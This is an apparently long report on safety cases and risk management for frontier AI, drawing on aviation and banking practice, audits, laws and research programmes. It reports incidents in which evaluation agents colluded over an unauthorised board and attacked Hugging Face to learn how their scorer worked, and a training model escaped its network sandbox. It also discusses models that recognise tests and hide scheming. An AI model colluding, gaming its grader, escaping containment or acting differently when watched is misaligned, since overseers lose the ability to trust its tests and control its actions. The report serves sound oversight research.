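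Buhl and colleagues then described how a developer might use a safety case. The developer writes it before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the board or a regulator decides. They distinguished it from the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish, which are general policies for all of a company's most capable models. A safety case covers one system, and it also has to justify the framework. If the framework allows release below a certain level of hacking ability, the developer has to explain in the safety case why that level is low enough.

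One sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in 10 million per year. The evidence includes capability tests, expert advice on which capabilities are dangerous, and a report by outside testers. Users may find ways to get more out of the model after release, so the sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software tools. After that year, the developer has to write a new case.

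The weak point is inferring a numerical risk from the test results. If a model fails a set of hacking puzzles, that is evidence that it can't do much damage, but it doesn't show that the annual risk is below one in 10 million rather than one in 10,000. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be good enough.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also made safety cases a research programme in 2024. In 2025, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe and help companies meet their commitments to governments. They also listed open questions about method, such as what the main claim should be and which notation to use. Researchers at the institute helped write templates for particular risks, including one for arguing that a model cannot help much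 with cyberattacks.

### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues, who work at the University of York's doctoral centre for safe AI, say that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of safety cases but left out much of the practice. Their main complaint is that AI developers usually argue that a model is safe after they have finished it, and mostly on the grounds that they tested it and found no serious problem. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking how bird strikes affect an engine. But they consider an aircraft safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence.

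AI developers make comparable decisions. They can filter information about weapons out of the training data, or reject an architecture that would hide a model's reasoning from people. A safety case that begins after training can't influence these decisions. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect risks at another.

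They also found missing arguments. In the cyberattack template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of how the evidence supports it. The email example has the same gap. In other work, they criticise a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases were meant to replace fixed rules with arguments specific to a system and its setting.

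A further problem is deciding what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues limit their analysis to catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much damage, and who decides. Safety engineers normally list hazards first, using STPA or another method, then set an acceptable level of risk for each.

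AI researchers usually justify adopting safety cases by pointing to their record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record came from using a set of techniques, and that if AI developers don't use those techniques, the record is weak evidence that their version works.

Part of the disagreement is about scope. Clymer and his co-authors deliberately focused on deployment and said that others could adapt their framework to training decisions, and Buhl and colleagues said much the same. There is also a practical obstacle. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker beam will change the strength of a wing, but an AI developer can't calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour, and so has to test the finished model anyway. Early decisions still belong in the safety case, but on their own they are weaker evidence than in aviation.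 Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on frontier AI.

### The York team's own case

As an example, Feakins and colleagues drew a safety case in GSN. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim by considering two hazards: that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it is deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For both hazards, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

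The paper works through the weapons hazard in more detail. Pretraining datasets contain dangerous knowledge and are too large for developers to remove all of it. RLHF teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but imperfectly. The developer therefore adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and RLHF may have made the model more inclined to flatter its users. A named person, the risk owner, must decide whether to accept these remaining risks and must record the reasons.

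In Britain, the usual standard for this decision is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The risk owner can stop adding precautions once further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this standard for human extinction, where the harm seems infinite and so even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. But if the harm really is infinite, no precaution can cost too much, so a developer who followed the standard strictly could never release the model.

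The worked case covers only two of many hazards, and its evidence comes from published research on various models. A developer would need results for its own model and an argument that each control works on that model. The diagram is still useful because it shows what is missing, and Feakins and colleagues present it as a foundation for later work.

### Evidence for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, warned in 2011 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe.

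In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as paperwork, which critics call "paper safety", and missed the danger.

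Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related objection in 2025, arguing that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to the AI version. This is right as a description of good practice, but the Nimrod case came from an industry with long experience of the method. The writers of a risk report can also conclude that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, whereas a safety case with that conclusion has failed. A company under pressure to release a model may then be tempted to change the argument instead of the model.

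Independent review reduces this temptation if the reviewers have enough access and time. Companies can also make someone responsible for finding flaws in the case, or carry out the hazard analysis before writing the argument. These measures address confirmation bias within the safety case, so a developer can both argue for safety and look for danger.

AI companies have used both formats. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Anthropic's promise to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports and plans for future safety work. Google DeepMind included safety cases in its 2025 framework and said its governance bodies would approve a response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold.

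### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

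The model could do harm before it was released, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned RL run on hold, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended its monitoring and began requiring staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

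On 20 September, a research model in training escaped its network restrictions and gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error in the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

During that pause, on 28 September, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they start or continue any frontier RL run, and that this documentation should ideally be a full safety case. The initial guidelines cover three technical areas:

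- **Alignment training:** Developers should use agents and people to find flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and adjust the scoring so that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Containment:** They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with models from the training run to find gaps, and store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

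*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026) describes how safety cases are reviewed. After the training team has written its case, another member of staff writes a dissent report identifying weaknesses and separately estimating the risk, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and this counts in their performance review. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

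OpenAI also wants developers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the results.

The dissent report directly addresses confirmation bias, though its author works for the same company and may not want to delay an important run. Requiring the case before training also addresses part of the York criticism, because the training team can still change its plans. But according to The Indian Express, the guidelines apply only to RL training, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company, so they start after pretraining and end before deployment. Feakins and colleagues warn against this kind of separation. The July attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule limited to training runs might not have covered it.

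OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because models become more complex in new ways at each level of ability. It was still preparing its framework for putting the guidelines into practice.

### What is now in use

By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its normal work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports on Control Room, a central system that authorises research jobs. OpenAI said that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. This requirement covers evaluations as well as training, so it is broader than the September guidelines. If a monitor or a staff member decides to stop a job, Control Room blocks further model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests to the models fail too.

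In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It reviews safety before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape from the sandboxes. The company relies more on containment during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on alignment after deployment, when the model has wider access.

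These statements, which come from the company itself, show that staff need an approved case to run a job, but not how strong the case has to be to be approved. A two-page document and a thorough analysis would both meet Control Room's requirement.

Outsiders have confirmed less. METR's investigation supports the account of the July attack, but it predates the new rules. In November, OpenAI agreed to assessments by four outside organisations. One of them, Transluce, will see safety case documents during a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the assessments but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) that California has meanwhile sued the company. The state's attorney general alleges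 that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but no court has yet tested that claim.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), they would set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the levels.

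### Models that recognise tests

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Engineers in the older industries never had this problem with their materials, because a pressure vessel under the same conditions behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected.

Feakins and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, as an example of reducing risk. A training method called deliberative alignment cut the measured rate of scheming, or secretly working against developers' intentions, from over 10% to under 1%. But the researchers found that the models often recognised they were being tested and were less likely to act covertly when they did. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

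Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes for real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer measures a rate of 5%. If further training leads it to recognise 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

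Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set a level above which work can't go ahead. They can look for signs that a model has recognised a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see this reasoning during training. If graders marked down answers for reasoning that mentioned suspicion of a test, training might teach the model to leave its suspicions out of the text while still acting on them.

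Monitoring a model's written reasoning only helps if that reasoning reflects what affects the model's behaviour. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect a model's unsafe behaviour, and proposes making it the main criterion for crossing the first capability level. The company has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so this evidence may become less reliable as developers need it more.

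Containment tests have the same weakness. When OpenAI has a model try to break out of a sandbox, a failed attempt is evidence of a secure sandbox only if the model really tried. A model that recognised the test and held back would make the sandbox look stronger than it is. Developers can also use human experts and other models to look for gaps, and they can cut the physical connection to the internet, which works however the model behaves in a test. Records of ordinary work inside the company also help, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there. But to collect them, the company has to give the model real access before it knows how the model will use it.

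## Risk limits, independent checks and audit borrowed from banking

OpenAI's rules for safety cases assign one staff member to write a dissent report. Banks have whole departments for this kind of work, because a trader who earns a bonus from a risky position is a poor judge of whether the bank should hold it. Three banking practices have counterparts in AI: banks separate the people who take risks from those who check the risks, have independent staff test the mathematical models behind their decisions, and set limits based on how much risk they have decided to accept.

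### Three lines of defence

In a bank, the first line of defence is the people who take risks, such as traders and lenders, and who must also manage them. The second line includes the risk and compliance departments, which help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors rather than management. If a trader exceeds a limit, a risk manager should notice and order the trader to reduce the risk. An auditor might later find that the risk manager let the same trader exceed the limit on 40 days in one year, and tell the board.

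*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed this structure for AI companies. The structure may have come from the military, sport or quality control. The Basel Committee suggested something similar for banks in 1999, and regulators began recommending the model itself after the financial crisis. When Schuett wrote, he found no sign in public documents that any big technology company or AI lab had adopted it.

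In his version, research leads and product managers form the first line. Final responsibility lies with an executive such as the chief scientist, and he advises against dividing it among several people because that would dilute it. The second line is a risk team under a chief risk officer, plus lawyers and compliance staff. Internal auditors, the third line, could examine the company's procedures, hire outside auditors, or have a team attack a model to see whether the first two lines missed anything. Big technology companies already had risk and audit departments, but these dealt mostly with risks to the business, such as lawsuits. Research labs usually had neither and would have to create them.

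Schuett expects this to help in three ways. Assigning roles can expose risks that two teams each assume the other is handling. Auditors can find procedures that look good on paper but fail in practice. Outside directors, who work part-time and depend on executives for information, get a second source inside the company.

### Independent checks on models

Banks use models to estimate, for instance, how many borrowers will default. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance, known as SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve reference number, on the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which meant that people who hadn't built a model, but had the knowledge and standing to get it changed, should examine it critically. They should check the theory behind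 the model and compare its predictions with results. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 320 do, the bank soon knows that something is wrong.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators jointly replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), now their main guidance on checking models. It keeps the emphasis on independent challenge, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a summary for banks. But for now it excludes generative AI and AI agents, the models that worry AI safety researchers most. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they are excluded because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The regulators planned to ask for information about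 banks' use of AI.

AI developers can still copy the principle of independent checking. Staff who didn't train a model can repeat its safety tests and try to elicit stronger capabilities than the training team did. Banks' other checks are harder to copy. A validator can inspect the theory behind a credit formula, but nobody can do this for a neural network's answers. There is also no large set of outcomes to check a prediction against when the prediction is that a model won't help anyone build a weapon.

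Auditors' independence is also a problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, describes early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the outside assessor, set the scope and could sometimes stop publication of bad results. It compares this to the conflicts of interest in financial auditing. The remedies it lists include paying for audits from a common fund, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and giving auditors a legal right to publish critical findings.

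### A risk tolerance and a pair of thresholds

A bank's board decides how much the bank can afford to lose, and managers divide that amount into limits for each trading desk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar process for AI, although it cites aviation and nuclear power as its models rather than banking. The framework comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that also built the cyber risk models described earlier. It begins with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as a maximum probability of a given amount of harm per year.

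The developer then chooses two indicators. The key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. The key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of misuse attempts they stop. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold of its own. If it can't, development stops until it can.

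In an invented case, a developer accepts at most a 1% chance per year that its model helps criminals cause $500 million in damage. Its analysts expect 200 serious attempts at misuse a year. They estimate that if the model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, each attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 0.1% chance of causing that much damage. Without safeguards, the chance per year would be

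$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the safeguards can let only 10 attempts through. The two thresholds are therefore 60% of tasks solved and 95% of attempts stopped.

A later model solves 80% of the tasks, and the analysts put the chance of damage at 0.5% per attempt. The tolerance then allows only two attempts a year to get through, so the safeguards have to stop 99% of them. If the best safeguards stop only 95%, the developer has to hold the model back or accept a risk of about 5% a year. As Campos and colleagues point out, any two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold) determine the third.

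All of this depends on the estimates that link a test score to damage. If criminals make 400 attempts instead of 200, safeguards that stop 95% let 20 through, and the first model's risk is 2%. A developer that had required safeguards to stop 97.5% from the start would still face a risk of 1%.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. US aviation rules, for example, allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until regulators do this for AI, developers should publish their own tolerance, because their choice of safeguards already implies one.

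A company that sets its own risk limit may also choose the wrong starting point. One standard method, described in Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 review, starts with how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability. That makes some sense for a bank, whose shareholders bear the first losses. But an AI developer could survive an accident that killed thousands of people elsewhere, so its ability to survive is a poor guide to what the public would accept.

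### What the companies' frameworks contain

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and link them to safeguards or decisions about release. They also divide some of the responsibility. Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided with the chief executive whether certain measures were sufficient, and a committee of OpenAI's board had an oversight role.

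In some respects the companies went further than the standards. Microsoft and Anthropic ran quick tests first and did a deeper evaluation only if those tests showed warning signs, a procedure that general risk standards rarely include. Some frameworks also had procedures for reporting serious incidents, which the main standards don't explicitly cover.

In SaferAI's terms, the companies' frameworks had risk indicators and some safeguards to go with them, but mostly lacked a stated risk tolerance to connect the two. Their thresholds tended to describe a catastrophe in words, without giving its probability or explaining why the company had chosen that threshold. Anthropic explained more than most, saying that it had loosely modelled its levels on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Even within one company, it was unclear whether a given level stood for the same risk in biology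 as in hacking, nor was it clear how a test score translates into likelihood and severity.

The companies have since revised their policies, but the February 2026 review found similar problems. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 even though each one passes. Developers' thresholds also often lack a safety margin for testing errors or failed safeguards.

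Capability thresholds have a practical advantage over limits on the probability of a catastrophe, because a developer can measure a test score today, while that probability depends on estimates that experts may dispute. A developer can combine the two by using the score for daily decisions and publishing the reasoning that links it to harm.

### Audits in law and by agreement

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most of these frameworks. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the 2026 review, the code requires developers to estimate risks, monitor models after release and apply thresholds for acceptable risk. The thresholds must include a safety margin, since, for example, a model may improve after testing or users may get around its safeguards. But the estimates don't have to be numbers, so a company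 can rate a risk as "moderate" without saying how likely the harm is.

An Illinois law known as SB 315 closely resembles laws in California and New York, except that it also requires outside audits (DLA Piper, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law concerns catastrophic risks, which a version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

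The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls for compliance work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This includes checking that the company follows its own published framework. Such an audit would fill a gap that Zvi Mowshowitz found in OpenAI's current outside assessments. Schuett distinguishes compliance audits from risk audits, which look for new dangers, and the Illinois requirement is mainly a compliance audit. A developer with lenient thresholds could therefore pass by sticking to them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so people harmed by a model can't sue under it.

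Lawyers disagree about where the idea for the audit came from. Before the governor signed the bill, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* described the audit as borrowed from financial and data privacy regulation. Cooley (2026) compares the audit with those the EU requires of large online platforms.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text takes up a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and commits each company to four layers of control:

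- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This resembles the three lines of defence with an outside auditor added, though the accord's drafters may not have had banks in mind. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, but the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. It also sets no acceptable level of risk. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended", so each company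 decides what its controls are meant to do. The signatories said it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

### Losses beyond a company's means

A bank's limits work partly because it has capital. If it has lent out $100 million, of which $10 million came from its shareholders, it can lose $6 million and still repay its depositors. Regulators also require more capital for riskier positions, so taking risks costs the bank money even in a good year. AI developers have no such buffer for the harm their models might do to others, and no buffer could be large enough for the worst cases. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they judge safety rules, so a pandemic that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion.

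Shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so a developer has too little financial reason to avoid a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. For example, a company worth $500 billion might earn another $1 billion by releasing a model that carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only about $0.5 billion, so the release is profitable for them. The nearest substitute developers have for capital is a safety margin, which makes the catastrophe less likely but doesn't pay for the damage or correct the incentive.

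Insurance could in principle pay for losses and put a price on risk. In practice, insurers accept AI risks they can measure and cap. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against AI models performing below an agreed level, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering similar cover with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. But insurers are moving to exclude AI from general policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims based on almost any use of AI.

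One reason for this caution is that AI failures can affect many firms at once. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim, their insurer pays about $10 million a year. If they all use the same model and their failures happen together, the insurer's average annual payout is the same, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. Insurers also lack a record of past losses from AI failures.

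*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks that no private insurer will take. Developers would have to pay it a fee that rises with the risk they create, which would give them a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. But Trout would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, so it would depend on the same kind of judgement as other estimates of catastrophic risk.

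### The record of the three lines

Many banks took ruinous risks before 2008 despite having risk managers and internal auditors. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge traders. Schuett lists similar criticisms. The first line earns more by taking risks than by reducing them, and the second may lack the expertise to object or may see only what the first chooses to show it. Groups that share responsibility may also each rely on the others.

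It's hard to say how much the crisis counts against the three lines model, because many risk professionals first heard of the model afterwards. Banks' value-at-risk estimates were also too low, so some managers may have followed the procedure and still approved dangerous positions. By 2021, 96% of financial institutions in a survey of audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had adopted the model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger drop in risk than managers of other units, but the survey didn't measure avoided losses.

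Defenders of the model can argue that separating duties helps even if nobody can quantify the risk. Carlucci and colleagues found four important safety responsibilities that have no named owner in AI companies' public documents, and a company can assign those without estimating probabilities. An internal auditor can also check whether the safety team had the test results before a release, or whether a manager overruled an objection without giving a reason.

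This argument works well for failures of procedure. It is weaker when the question is whether a model is too dangerous. A bank's risk manager can point to a position that is over its limit, but a chief risk officer at an AI company with no stated risk tolerance has only an opinion, and has to defend it against a research lead who knows the model better and whose work brings in the revenue. Even a rough threshold would strengthen the risk officer's position if the company set it before anyone saw the test results, because the research lead would then have to ask the board for an exception.

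## Joint research programmes and what they produced

AI researchers took many methods from other fields' books and papers without working with specialists in those fields. Since 2022, a few programmes have tried to get the fields to work together directly. They include the Reward Reports proposal for documenting AI systems, a grant scheme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a £59 million programme at a British research agency, and a doctoral centre at the University of York.

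### Reward Reports

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed that developers keep a running record of what an AI system optimises, why they chose that objective and what happened after release. Developers would also record their assumptions, so that regulators, users and other affected people could check whether the system behaves as the developers expected. The five authors worked at Cornell, Hugging Face, Harvard Law School and the Queensland University of Technology, with support from two research centres at Berkeley and from the Mozilla Foundation.

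Earlier formats such as model cards, which summarise a model's tested performance, describe a system at one moment. A Reward Report is meant to follow three kinds of feedback that change a system or its surroundings over time. In their white paper from earlier the same year, Gilbert and colleagues illustrate these with heating:

- Control feedback links the state to the action. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heater on or off by a fixed rule.
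- Behavioural feedback links past results to the rule. A smart thermostat checks how steady it has kept the room and adjusts how quickly it turns on the heater.
- Exogenous feedback passes through the rest of the world. If enough homes have smart thermostats, people may change their idea of a comfortable home, and a whole town's demand for electricity may shift.

RL deals with the first two by design. Exogenous feedback usually involves things the system can't observe, so people have to look for it. The white paper also connects four design choices with a typical risk each:

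| Design choice | What the designer decides | Typical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | How far ahead the system plans | Information flows between parties who shouldn't share it |
| Defining rewards | What counts as success | Reward hacking |
| Pruning information | Which states and actions the system works with | Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation |
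| Training multiple agents | Whether several systems compete, cooperate or work side by side | Goodhart's law |

A very short or very long planning horizon can cause trouble. A self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead may slam on its brakes just before every stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms other drivers. One that plans many miles ahead may crawl along to save fuel or to prepare for a distant traffic jam.

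A Reward Report has six parts: basic details of the system, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions it affects, the technical implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. Designers list the quantities in the reward and the "oversight metrics", which they monitor but leave out of the reward. They set a date for the next review and name events that would trigger an earlier one. A changelog records every revision and the reason for it.

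The most detailed example is a hypothetical traffic controller for an exit from State Route 24, a freeway in California. Self-driving cars that subscribe to it receive advice on lanes and acceleration, and by following this advice they smooth out stop-and-go waves for everyone. The reward at each moment is

$$r = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v| - \alpha \sum_i \max(h_{\max} - h_i,\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the target of 25 metres per second, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between subscribed car $i$ and the vehicle in front. The minimum gap $h_{\max}$ is one second and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two subscribed cars follow at 0.6 seconds, the reward is $25 - 5 - 0.08 = 19.92$. A collision ends the simulation, so the controller loses all later reward. Nothing in the formula refers to the type of vehicle or to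 the streets beyond the exit.

The changelog starts in October 2020 with a system that exists only in simulation. In January 2021 the controller starts a road trial, and the state transport department agrees to review it with the cities of Berkeley and Oakland every six weeks. The controller then earns less reward than in simulation. Engineers find that 500 metres of simulated road is too short for traffic waves to form, and extend it to 800 metres. Later they notice that the controller holds up diesel vehicles, and residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain about new traffic. The designers start measuring how many diesel vehicles get through and add the problem to the list of known failures. A task force works on a solution.

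The deployment is invented, so it can't show that keeping a log helps. But Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report on a real system, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. Users responded positively to only about 4% of its messages and marked about 1% as off-topic. Because so few people gave any feedback, the report warns that the chatbot may be far worse than these figures suggest. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model or what kind of public controversy would make it do so.

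Meta's team helped with this Reward Report but did not write it, so it isn't an example of a developer adopting the practice. As of January 2023, there were no refinements to the chatbot to record in its changelog. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public repository for further reports, and their white paper recommends that regulators use such reports to oversee RL in safety-critical areas. They didn't test whether keeping a Reward Report helps designers make better decisions.

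### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, the NSF offered universities and non-profit research organisations $20 million over two years to study the safety of systems with machine learning components. It ran the programme with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it. The NSF barred employees of both organisations from taking part in any proposal, even unpaid.

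The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), required evidence of safety "end to end", meaning for the whole system. Suppose a drone finds its way by camera, and its designers prove that the controller avoids every obstacle whose position it knows. If the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, the proof doesn't cover those cases. Applicants therefore had to do the following:

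- Say in plain English what safety meant for their system.
- List the conditions in the environment under which it would hold.
- Provide a technique for measuring how far the system met that standard.
- Test the technique by rigorous simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

Teams could apply for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they included experiments on an actual system. The NSF excluded work that improved safety only as a side effect of better accuracy. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

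NSF announced 11 first-round awards worth $10.9 million. By December 2023, Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, was describing two of them at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the projects concerned robots, vehicles or other physical systems:

- Princeton researchers planned a supervisor that monitors a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary.
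- A team at the University of Virginia would search for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software.
- Virginia Tech and Berkeley would stress-test learning systems in power grids.
- Three universities led by Michigan would develop safety guarantees for distributional RL, which estimates the whole distribution of rewards instead of only the average.

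Two of the 11 dealt with generative AI. The NSF later awarded $800,000 to a team at the University of Illinois to monitor, improve and certify the large models behind products such as chatbots (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*).

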